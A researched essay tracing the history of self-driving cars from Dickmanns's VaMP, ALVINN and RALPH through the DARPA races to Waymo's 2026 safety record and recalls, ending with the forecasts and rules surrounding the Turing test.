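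The 1987 demonstration, a drive of more than 20 km, nevertheless changed the plans of the European car industry. Its Prometheus research project had intended to guide cars by buried wires, much as in the automated highways that American engineers had studied for decades. After the drive, the project switched to cameras, and for the next seven years it funded computer vision research in much of Europe.

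In October 1994, Dickmanns's group and Daimler-Benz drove two Mercedes sedans on a highway near Paris in normal three-lane traffic. One of them, the group's own VaMP, used about 60 small processors in parallel. The table compares VaMP with the American vehicles of 1986.

| Vehicle | Top speed | Processing time | Distance covered in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navlab, 1986 | 0.36 km/h | About 5 seconds per laser scan | 0.5 m |
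| ALV, 1986 | 20 km/h | Just over 2 seconds per image | 11 m |
| VaMP, 1994 | 130 km/h | 0.08 seconds per image | 3 m |

VaMP could track up to six vehicles ahead and six behind, at distances of up to about 100 meters and with errors of 2% to 8%. It represented each vehicle as a box around the lower part of the body, because reflections in the windows would have made the estimates worse. It could keep a safe distance from another car, but it could not recognize objects in general. According to Dickmanns, programs of the late 1980s and early 1990s could not recognize traffic signs or moving people fast enough to be useful while driving.

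City driving requires recognizing pedestrians, which highway drivers can go hours without doing, but few researchers were working on that problem. Dickmanns counted the institutions that presented research at four meetings of the main conference on intelligent vehicles between 1994 and 2000. He found 55 working on detecting vehicles and 47 on detecting roads, but only 19 on recognizing other things, such as signs and people, and 12 on crossroads and related tasks.

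### ALVINN

Both these approaches depended on engineers deciding what a road looks like. Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, tried to have a program learn this from examples. His ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a network of simple units in three layers. Each unit multiplied the signals it received by adjustable weights, added them up, and passed on a signal that depended on the total. The paper *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) details the first version.

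| Layer | Units | What they represented |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 960 | A camera image of 30 by 32 points, using only blue light, in which the road stood out best |
| Input | 256 | A laser image of 8 by 32 points, showing how near things were |
| Input | 1 | Whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image |
| Hidden | 29 | Patterns that the network found for itself |
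| Output | 45 | Steering directions, from sharp left to sharp right |
| Output | 1 | Whether the road is lighter or darker than its surroundings now |

Every input unit was connected to every hidden unit, and every hidden unit to every output unit, for a total of about 36,600 connections. The vehicle steered in the direction of the most active output unit. During training, the target activation was 1.00 for the correct direction, 0.89 for the directions on either side, 0.61 for the next pair, and so on down to 0.10, so a nearly correct answer counted as better than one that was far off.

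Pomerleau trained this version on simulated roads rather than on a human driver's steering. It would have been difficult to photograph enough real roads in enough conditions, and moving the camera would have meant taking the pictures again. He therefore wrote a program with nearly 200 adjustable settings, including the road's width, its curve and the size of shadows, and used it to generate 1,200 images. For each image, the correct answer was the curve that would bring the vehicle back to the middle of the road within a few meters. The training method, back-propagation, compared the network's output with this answer and changed every weight slightly to reduce the error.

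After 40 passes through the images, the network chose a direction within two steps of the correct one about 90% of the time on new simulated roads. It then steered the Navlab along a 400-meter path through woods on the campus, in sunny fall weather, at half a meter per second. A conventional program had recently driven the same path at twice that speed, but on a much faster computer, the Warp. Training the network had taken half an hour, while the conventional programs had taken months of development and tuning to perform similarly.

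The network also learned its own features. Its hidden units responded to whole roads in particular positions when all the training roads had the same width, but to single road edges when the widths varied, because an edge was then a better guide than the whole shape. Engineers would have had to redesign a conventional program to make the same change.

#### Learning from a human driver

In the 1989 paper, training on a human driver was still a plan. It had become the normal method by the later version, which Pomerleau describes in Moonshot's podcast episode *Self-Driving Cars*. Someone drove for about five minutes while the program matched each camera image to the position of the steering wheel. This version had the same 960 camera inputs, but only 4 hidden units and 30 steering directions. Pomerleau remembers about 4,000 connections, close to the 3,960 calculated from the layer sizes.

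Chuck Thorpe, who ran the Navlab project, recalls that Pomerleau shrank the network to make it faster, going from 100 hidden units to 50, then 25 and finally 4, and found that 3 did not work. Thorpe's numbers may be approximate, since they don't include the 29 units in the 1989 paper. The Warp also helped because it multiplied and added very quickly, and the network's calculations consisted almost entirely of those two operations.

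Pomerleau foresaw a serious problem with training the network on a human's driving before he tried it. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the network sees few images from near the edge. Sooner or later it makes a small steering error and the car drifts to one side. The camera image no longer resembles the training images, so the next steering decision is likely to be worse, and the car drifts further. The network therefore needs examples of recovering from mistakes, which a careful driver does not provide.

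It would be impractical to have someone swerve around a public road to provide examples of steering back on course, so Pomerleau proposed training the network on simulated roads first. The simulator could place the vehicle anywhere on the road and calculate the correct way back. It could also supply conditions that a short drive might not include.

#### What ALVINN could not do

By 1991 ALVINN could steer at highway speed. Pomerleau recalls driving about 100 miles from Pittsburgh to Lake Erie on a quiet Sunday morning, with the network steering almost all the way. For the most part, though, it controlled only the steering, and he kept his hands just above the wheel.

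Thorpe told FreakTakes that the network's main limitation was that it steered without forming any description of the world. It could not represent another car, a junction or a destination. When Pomerleau replaced the laser image in the first version with one that showed no obstacles, the steering was not noticeably worse, so the network had made little use of the laser data. On longer drives around Pittsburgh, separate programs had to stop the van for obstacles, recognize landmarks, follow a map and take over on sharp turns, where ALVINN did not work. Todd Jochem, another student, worked on training several networks for different kinds of road and switching between them.

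Thorpe remembers the project's first reaction to neural networks as "Haven't they proved that neural nets aren't going to work?" He let Pomerleau try anyway. By his account, when he asked the project's skeptical sponsors at DARPA whether Pomerleau could use the robot, they agreed and said this would disprove neural networks once and for all. In the same period, Raj Reddy was letting Kai-Fu Lee try hidden Markov models despite his own doubts. Both stories come from interviews given decades later by people who knew how things had turned out. The publicity for *Self-Driving Cars in the 1980s (!) with Dean Pomerleau* (2026), an interview from Machine Learning: How Did We Get Here?, describes the research community as shocked by ALVINN. The 1989 paper claims only that the network was comparable to the university's best conventional program under limited conditions.

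Any shock had faded by 2002, when Dickmanns wrote that researchers had tried neural networks for finding roads and lanes, but that the networks "seem to have disappeared in the meantime". He was accurately describing the field as he saw it, about ten years before deep networks transformed computer vision.

### RALPH and the crossing of the United States

Pomerleau had given up on ALVINN by early 1995. According to Jochem's account in Crowe (2015), *Back to the Future*, Pomerleau decided that the network trained too slowly and could not be made to work on every type of road, in all weather and light. He thought of a better method while driving through a snowstorm in the Rocky Mountains, and built a new program in about four months. Jochem says that Pomerleau junked ALVINN and started over, though some later accounts describe the new program as an improved neural network.

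The new program was RALPH, the Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler. It estimated how the road curved and where the car was in its lane, and a motor turned the steering wheel accordingly. RALPH depended less on painted lines because it could use any visible feature that ran along the road, including curbs, oil stains and the ruts left by other cars in snow.

The system cost under $20,000 and ran on a single office computer powered from the cigarette lighter. Delco, a car parts maker, donated a 1990 Pontiac minivan that was bound for the junkyard. On July 23, 1995, Pomerleau and Jochem set off for San Diego, paying for food and hotels partly by selling T-shirts. RALPH steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%.

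At 55 miles per hour, 52 miles is a little under an hour of driving, on a trip that took seven days. The total does not show how often someone had to take over, but there must have been several interventions, because Pomerleau remembers the longest as a few miles of new pavement without lane markings. RALPH also struggled at sunset, when the car was heading west into the sun with dead insects on the windshield.

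The 98.2% refers only to steering. People controlled the speed, using cruise control on the highway, and watched for traffic. They also helped with perception near exit ramps, where RALPH might follow the lane marking that curved away. One of them pressed a key to hide that half of the image until the car had passed the ramp. These miles still counted as steered by computer.

Later that year, VaMP drove more than 1,600 km from Munich to Odense, Denmark, controlling both steering and speed. Dickmanns reports that the human driver did not have to intervene for about 95% of the distance. The other 5% is about 80 km (50 miles), nearly the same as on the American trip, which was almost three times as long. Because VaMP handled more of the driving task, the percentages do not show which system perceived the road better.

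Dickmanns's group recorded the reasons for each intervention. At roadworks, temporary yellow lines crossed the usual white ones, and the black-and-white cameras could not tell them apart. The cameras also could not cope with low sun, dark tunnels and strong shadows. The program had trouble with cars that cut in close ahead, because it used the point where a car touched the road to estimate its distance, and VaMP's hood hid the nearest 6 meters. Turk and colleagues had already listed low sun and shadows as difficulties in 1987. Computers were much faster by 1995, but the cameras still could not handle such a wide range of light.

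By 1997, several groups could make a car follow a lane using an ordinary PC. An Italian group made its own long test drive that year, which Dickmanns says showed there was still room for improvement. The car industry mostly turned to simpler products. Computer vision still didn't recognize vehicles reliably enough in all weather and light, so carmakers chose radar for their first cruise control systems that kept a distance from the car ahead. Mercedes began offering one in 2000. The first products to use cameras warned drivers when they were leaving their lane.

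### What the researchers expected and what they remember

The documents of the 1980s mostly describe researchers' immediate plans. In 1987, Thorpe and Kanade planned to add the Warp computer, with a hundred times the processing power of their workstations, and to make the Navlab able to handle curves and build its own maps. In 1989, Pomerleau planned tests in more kinds of weather and light, and a version of his system for off-road driving. These plans show what the researchers thought was limiting their progress, but not when they expected a car to drive itself.

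Dickmanns's 2002 paper contains clearer forecasts, although it was published after the period it describes. He estimated that human-like vision would need 100 to 1,000 times the computing power available in the mid-1990s. This would take 10 to 15 years if power doubled every 18 months, and he did not expect enough computing power before about 2010. He had "no doubt" that machines would match the average human driver within a few decades. He left the next generation to decide, using accident statistics, whether fully autonomous vehicles would ever be on the road.

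Using car industry sources, he also set out the order in which he expected driving systems to arrive. Cruise control and lane warnings would come first, followed by help in slow traffic, driving on country roads, driving in inner cities and finally autonomous vehicles, which he listed with a question mark. He warned that the dates could be well off but thought the sequence "reasonably sure". It was based on the assumption that a car would have to master easier roads before harder ones. Waymo later found another way to make city driving easier, by mapping the streets in detail first.

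Hebert told Automated in 2026 that people used to ask him constantly when self-driving cars would arrive, and that he always refused to answer. He said the answer depended too much on whether the company had mapped the area, how many pedestrians there were, and whether the conditions were familiar. Different conditions might even need different sensors and training. Nothing in the interview confirms that he never gave a date, but his reason for caution is sound, because each of the vehicles in this section performed very differently on different roads.

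Hebert said on the podcast that the basic technology had been ready for "quite some time", and that people consistently underestimated the work of testing a vehicle until it was safe to use around the public. His claim is narrower than the podcast's full title, which refers to what everyone got wrong about AI. He did not say when the technology became ready, but it can hardly have been by 1991, when he co-wrote the paper that called perception an obstacle, or by 1995, when RALPH needed help at exit ramps.

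In Carnegie Mellon University's *Driving a Revolution*, Thorpe recalls an intense period in which "we felt like we were inventing the future". Pomerleau mainly remembers how limited the equipment was, and has calculated that the first van's bulky computer had about a sixth of the power of an Apple Watch. He also says he knew ALVINN's shortcomings well enough to predict, from the road ahead, when it would have trouble. That knowledge made his test drives safer, but an ordinary passenger would not have had it.

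A calculation shows why Hebert's point about testing matters. By a standard statistical rule, if a system drives *n* miles without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate in similar driving is below about 3/*n* per mile. So even if RALPH had steered all 2,849 miles without help, the trip would have ruled out only failure rates above about one per 950 miles, and only on similar highways with a person controlling the speed.

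## Self-driving from the desert races to robotaxis, 2004 to 2026

The cars that made the long drives of 1995 had someone behind the wheel. In 2004 DARPA offered a million dollars to the team whose vehicle crossed a stretch of the Mojave Desert fastest, with nobody inside or steering by radio.

### The DARPA races

| Race | Course | Finalists | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 | Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, 7.4 miles |
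| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5 | Stanford's Stanley, 6 hours 54 minutes |
| November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets, with traffic | 11 | 6 | Carnegie Mellon's Boss, 4 hours 10 minutes |

Sandstorm got stuck on an embankment at a hairpin bend after completing 5% of the course. In the next race, nineteen months later, all but one of the finalists got further.

The desert races left out much of what makes driving hard. In 2005 DARPA gave each team almost 3,000 GPS points two hours before the start, along with speed limits and the width of the permitted corridor. The organizers paused vehicles by radio when one had to pass another. A vehicle mostly had to stay inside a known corridor and avoid rocks, posts and ditches.

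The 2007 race took place on a closed air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic law, take turns at four-way stops and merge with dozens of cars driven by professionals. But the course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and Boss averaged only about 14 miles per hour.

### Laser range-finders and maps

The cameras of the 1980s and 1990s recorded brightness and color, from which a program had to infer distance. A laser range-finder, or lidar, measures distance directly by sending out a pulse of light and timing the echo. Light travels about 0.3 meters per nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds has covered 60 meters, and the surface is 30 meters away. Lidar does not assume flat ground, works at night, and is not confused by shadows on the road, so several of the Autonomous Land Vehicle's worst problems mattered much less.

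Stanley carried five laser scanners on its roof, which found obstacles reliably up to about 22 meters ahead. That range was enough for driving at 25 miles per hour, but the team thought it needed 35 to win. To see further, the program learned the colors of ground that the lasers had just found to be smooth, then looked for the same colors further away in a camera image. The Navlab had also updated its road colors after every image, but it learned them only from its own previous classification of the road, without an independent check like the one Stanley's lasers provided.

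Five of the six finishers in 2007 used a new spinning lidar scanner with 64 lasers, which measured more than a million points a second all around the car. The points become sparser with distance. Neighboring beams 0.4 degrees apart are 35 centimeters apart at 50 meters, so only about five of them hit a standing adult. Lidar also does not detect the color of a traffic light.

Google began its self-driving project, now Waymo, in 2009 and hired several veterans of the races. The project relied on maps much more than the race teams had. Employees first drove each street with the sensors running, and the company used the recordings to build a three-dimensional map of curbs, lanes, signs and traffic lights. A car that later drives the street compares its laser scan with the map to find its position to within centimeters. Lane markings hidden by snow or glare matter less because the map already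 contains them. The map also narrows down where in the image to look for a traffic light, and anything solid that is missing from the map is probably a vehicle, a person or another obstacle.

This replaces the task of finding the road with the easier one of detecting what has changed since the last visit. But it works only on streets the company has mapped, a restriction that analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) still raise about Waymo's safety record. It also helps less where the street has changed, for example at roadworks.

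### What deep networks changed after 2012

Lasers and maps could show that something was standing at the curb, but not reliably whether it was a child or a mailbox. Few of Dickmanns's colleagues had worked on this recognition problem in the 1990s.

ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, became the main test of image recognition. In its yearly competition, programs learned from about 1.2 million photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

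| Year | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 15.3% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.6% |

The 2012 winner was a deep network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. The best of the other teams had an error rate of 26.2%, no better than the year before. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976, writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that deep learning "unexpectedly crushed" many other approaches to computer vision.

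The Toronto network was convolutional, a type of network that Kunihiko Fukushima had described in 1979. It applied the same small filters at every position in the image, so it did not have to learn separately what a wheel looks like in each corner. It had about 60 million adjustable weights, compared with about 4,000 in the later version of ALVINN, and trained for five or six days on two graphics chips.

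Andrej Karpathy tested himself on 1,500 of the photographs and got 5.1% wrong, so by that standard machines reached parity in 2015. A second person got 12% wrong on a smaller sample. As with transcription, the date of parity depends partly on which person the machines are compared with.

#### From photographs to streets

A self-driving car's program has to find every vehicle and person in view and put a box around each, not just name the main object in a photograph. In 2013 Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley ran a deep network on about 2,000 candidate regions of each image and beat the best earlier score on a standard detection test by more than 30%. Their method took many seconds per image. By 2015 other programs took a fifth of a second or less, during which a car at 30 miles per hour moves less than 3 meters.

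Pedestrians were harder because they are small, change shape and stand behind things. On a widely used test of video filmed from a car, a leading method of the 2000s missed 68% of them at an acceptable level of false alarms. In 2015, a Google team that included Krizhevsky cut this to 26% while processing 15 images a second. Missing a quarter of pedestrians would still be disastrous if a car relied on single camera images, but it gets many images of the same person, and lidar can detect that something is there even when the network has not recognized it.

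### Why recognizing objects was not enough

#### Predicting what people will do

In 2007 the MIT and Cornell vehicles collided at low speed during the DARPA race, even though each had detected the other. The two teams later concluded that one cause was a failure to anticipate what the other vehicle would do.

A similar weakness contributed to a death in March 2018, when an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The program classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the program ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it did not detect in time that she was crossing. The employee assigned to watch the road was looking at a phone.

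*TeraSim* (2025) describes an experiment that separates perception from the rest of driving. Researchers gave the planning program of Autoware, an open-source driving system, perfect information about traffic lights and everything around it in a simulated city. The system still crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. Autoware is not Waymo's software, and some of the crashes may reflect the simulator more than real traffic, but the system was far from safe enough even without perception errors.

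#### Rare events

Suppose a strange situation arises once every million miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet it once a century. Waymo's cars now drive about 6 million miles a week, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch, so they would meet it about six times a week.

Some rare events also affect many cars at once. On December 20, 2025, much of San Francisco lost power. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a remote employee a request to confirm. Waymo said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests came in faster than the staff answered them, and waiting cars blocked intersections. The cars had mostly interpreted the lights correctly, but the company had designed the confirmation procedure for a smaller fleet and smaller outages.

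In November 2026 Waymo recalled its whole fleet twice on the same day. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signaled by hand. The other concerned cars entering closed freeway lanes, which happened in eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. In another incident, a car tried to overtake officers who were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. A program could recognize every vehicle there without working out that the officers wanted everyone to stay back.

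Roadworks forced human drivers to take over from Dickmanns's VaMP in 1995. Waymo's cars have far better sensors, but CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the company had already recalled thousands of them earlier in 2026. The same kind of failure recurred within months.

#### Proving that a car is safe

American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. The calculation follows from the rule that *n* miles without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/*n* at that confidence level. They estimated that 100 test cars driving day and night would need about twelve and a half years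 to cover the distance.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is almost exactly the required distance, but the calculation assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars, whoever was at fault. In one such crash, in January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. Researchers have therefore mostly compared less severe crashes, which happen often enough to measure.

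### Forecasts and events

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank Levy and Richard Murnane | 2004 | Driving in traffic will resist automation (no date) | Six vehicles drove in traffic on closed streets in 2007 |
| Chris Urmson | 2015 | His 11-year-old son will not need a license, which he could get in four and a half years | Waymo opened a driverless service in part of the Phoenix area in 2020 |
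| Elon Musk | December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla's cars still needed a supervising driver |
| Elon Musk | October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | It did not |
| Elon Musk | April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | None |
| Elon Musk | July 2025 | Tesla's service probably covers half the US population by the end of 2025 | It covered parts of Texas and California |
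| Rodney Brooks | January 2018 | A driverless taxi with fixed stops in a major US city, no earlier than 2021 | Phoenix suburbs in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 |
| Rodney Brooks | January 2018 | The same, but with pickup and drop-off anywhere in its area, no earlier than 2032 | San Francisco, open to everyone in 2024, with remote help |

In *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Levy and Murnane were too pessimistic about automating driving. They used the left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that computers could not take over, because it was hard to imagine anyone finding the rules that a driver follows. They were probably right that the rules are hard to find, but wrong to assume that automation needed them, because a network can learn part of the skill from examples. Many speech researchers had made a similar mistake in 2003 when they said that recognizers would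 never abandon hidden Markov models.

Urmson had led the technical work on Boss and was running Google's project when he spoke about his son. His deadline was late 2019, and he presented it as a commitment by his team more than a forecast. It would have been about a year too early for a boy living in certain suburbs of Phoenix, but almost anywhere else in the country a teenager without a license still needs someone to drive. A year later, he publicly gave a much better forecast, though it is harder to score. He said self-driving cars might take three years or thirty, depending on where and in what weather people wanted to use them.

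Musk was consistently too optimistic. In 2015 he promised that Tesla would reach complete autonomy within two years. When the company's robotaxis first took passengers in Austin, almost ten years later, they still carried an employee to supervise them. Such promises help a company sell cars and raise money, so they may not show when Musk really expected the technology to work.

Brooks made his forecasts in reaction to "an immense amount of hype" (Brooks, 2022, *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*). In his latest assessment, his forecasts for cars, robots and space travel held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall. His forecast for taxis that stop anywhere looks about eight years too pessimistic, unless the human help behind the service disqualifies it. He has a separate category for achievements that look complete but depend on human help that companies do not disclose.

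A "no earlier than" date is also a safer forecast than Musk's, because it fails only if the event comes early. For example, Brooks predicted that the first freeway lane reserved for driverless cars would open no earlier than 2021, and this will remain correct however late the lane opens.

Growth forecasts were wrong too, even after the technology worked. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reported that Waymo's weekly rides had risen from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and estimated that they could reach a million by early 2026. They had reached 500,000 by March 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Waymo aimed for a million by the end of 2026, which FutureSearch considers very unlikely.

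Dickmanns's forecast of the order in which driving systems would arrive has proved partly right. He expected cars to master country roads before inner cities. Waymo started with city streets and did not offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025. Freeway traffic is simpler, but a mistake at 65 miles per hour does more damage, and stopping for help is dangerous.

### Driverless service in late 2026

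In a March 2026 interview, Waymo's co-chief executive said the company had 3,000 cars and provided half a million rides a week in 11 US cities. It has since grown in some respects.

| Measure | Latest figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 4,488 | November 2026 |
| Metropolitan areas | 15 | November 2026 |
| Paid rides a week, United States | "Over half a million" | November 2026 |
| Rides a week, California | About 357,000 | September 2026 |
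| Freeway rides | None | Since mid-November 2026 |

The number of vehicles comes from the recall filings. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, gives the number of cities as 15, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts 13 operating areas. San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa opened to anyone with the app only on October 14, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

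Waymo's fleet is 50% larger than in March, but its published ride figure has hardly changed. The California numbers are more informative because companies must report them to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that rides in September were 50% higher than a year earlier, but only about 8% above the weekly peak in April. Waymo's cars carried no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove in the state between July and September.

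Waymo still relies on **remote assistance**. In those three months, its remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California, about 4 times per 100 rides or once every 206 miles. They advise the car but do not drive it, which is why Waymo calls the rides driverless. Other workers close doors that passengers leave open and tow stuck cars. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether the business makes money. The rate per mile did not fall between quarters, so more driving has so far required proportionally more help.

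On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, and they remain suspended. This was the second halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. Nobody was hurt when the cars entered closed lanes.

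Brooks ranks Amazon's Zoox a very distant second among American companies and says Tesla's service is not operational in the same sense. General Motors suspended Cruise, the early leader, in 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a person whom another car had just hit. It closed Cruise in December 2024. In China, Baidu reported about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

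*Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* found one accident per 42,017 miles for self-driving test cars between 2014 and 2017, compared with about one per 500,000 miles for ordinary cars. These rates aren't directly comparable, because California required companies to report even trivial damage, while ordinary drivers often report nothing.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, has since tried to correct for this. It reviewed reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. If the same share held for the older accidents, which is only a guess, the test cars had one such accident every 190,000 miles. Their rate would still have been higher than the human rate, but less than three times as high.

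Several later comparisons favor Waymo:

- Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, studied 7.1 million driverless miles up to October 2023. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) gives their results as 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police.
- The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended this to 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek, it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.
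- *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Claims for injury were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars.
- IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles.

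Waymo's staff wrote the first two studies, so the last, from IIHS, is especially useful. It also shows how much the result depends on the method. In San Francisco, IIHS found a reduction of only 35%, while Waymo's website reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Waymo counts injury crashes, covers a longer period and adjusts the human rate for the streets where its cars drive most. The adjusted human rate for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, over three times the rate for Phoenix. Even if the true human rate were half the adjusted figure, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 80% lower. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo did 4% worse than human drivers, but the sample was small.

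Waymo's figures to June 2026 imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance matters with so few crashes, but even the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is about 9, or 85% fewer than for human drivers. The true number could be somewhat higher than 3, because Waymo records a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

None of Waymo's comparisons covers freeways. All of them use an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which is easier to beat than a careful, sober driver would be.

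### When did machines learn to drive?

| Milestone date | Year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 2007 | Vehicles with nobody inside drove in traffic on closed streets |
| Demonstration | 2015 | A Google car carried a blind man, alone, through Austin |
| Parity | 2023 | Waymo had fewer injury crashes per mile than people, on mapped city streets |
| Routine use | 2020 | The public could ride in part of the Phoenix area |
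| Routine use | 2024 | Anyone could ride in San Francisco |

The 2015 date for the demonstration rests on a single ride, which proves little, so some people would choose a later date. Others would choose 1995 or earlier, but the cars of that time needed a person to watch for traffic. Waymo's fully driverless cars covered only 65,000 miles between January 2019 and September 2020, according to *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users*. The parity date is the end of the first large comparison, so Waymo's cars may have reached parity earlier.

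Routine use causes the most disagreement, partly because "self-driving car" has changed its meaning. Brooks points out that it used to mean a family car that could take its owner anywhere, and now usually means a taxi service. Mathews (2024) reported in *Alphabet's robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership* that Waymo was already giving more than 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024, so routine use in the newer sense had clearly arrived in a few cities. It has not arrived in the older sense, because no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, according to IIHS.

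Access to driverless cars depends heavily on location. San Francisco residents can use one every day, but someone in rural Montana has probably never seen one. Waymo's cars drive 6 million miles a week, about one in every ten thousand miles that Americans drive.

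## The Turing test: forecasts, attempts and passes

Whether a machine passes the Turing test depends on how long the judges have, what they know about machines and how many of them it has to fool, because conversation has no obvious measure of success like the crash rate in driving. Forecasters have had different versions of the test in mind, so some of their dates contradict each other less than they seem to.

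### Turing's two forecasts

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to pass as the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked how often the interrogator would be wrong if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper, a man replaces the woman. This gives the version most people now mean by the Turing test, where an interrogator questions a person and a machine that pretends to be a person.

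Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with room for about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. The machines would therefore win at least three games in ten. He was predicting less than indistinguishability from people, since an interrogator guessing at random would be right half the time. Later contests used the three-in-ten figure as a pass mark, though Turing didn't call it one.

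The hardware arrived on schedule, since an ordinary new computer in 2000 had roughly a billion binary digits (125 megabytes) of memory. *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024) describes such a capacity as fanciful speculation in 1950, when the Manchester computer that Turing worked with had a main memory about a million times smaller. But nobody in 2000 had a program that could use the memory to talk convincingly.

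Turing gave a much longer period in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), a discussion that the BBC broadcast twice in January 1952. His test was now slightly different. A jury questions one hidden witness at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man, and the machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of the jurors, who should not be experts on machines. The mathematician Max Newman supposed it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Turing agreed and said it would take "at least 100 years".

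Taken literally, standing "any chance" is an easier standard than winning three games in ten, so the difference in standards does not explain the longer period. The difference in questioners may explain it, since the 1950 forecast was about an average person with five minutes, while Newman imagined a leading mathematician at the keyboard and mentioned no time limit. But the interrogator of 1950 could also ask anything, including chess problems and requests for a sonnet. Turing may also have been more hopeful in print than in private. According to Jack Copeland's introduction to a reprint of the 1950 paper, Turing's friend Robin Gandy said that Turing meant it less as a contribution to philosophy than as propaganda. The 1950 forecast points to about 2000, and the other to 2052 or later.

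### A bet and a survey

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The loser's $20,000 goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Both men explain their reasoning in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002).

Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience, through their bodies, senses and emotions. Much of this knowledge is tacit, so a machine could not learn it from books, and a smart judge could expose the machine by asking what it is like to be human. Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing exponentially and scientists to work out how the brain operates, perhaps with scanners the size of blood cells. Engineers would then copy its methods. He also believed that no set of tricks could get a machine through a properly designed test without human-level intelligence.

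The rules, in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), are much stricter than Turing's:

- Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours each. That makes 24 hours of interviews.
- The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.
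- A committee chooses the judges and the people. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their nominees, hold two of its three seats and normally choose the third member.

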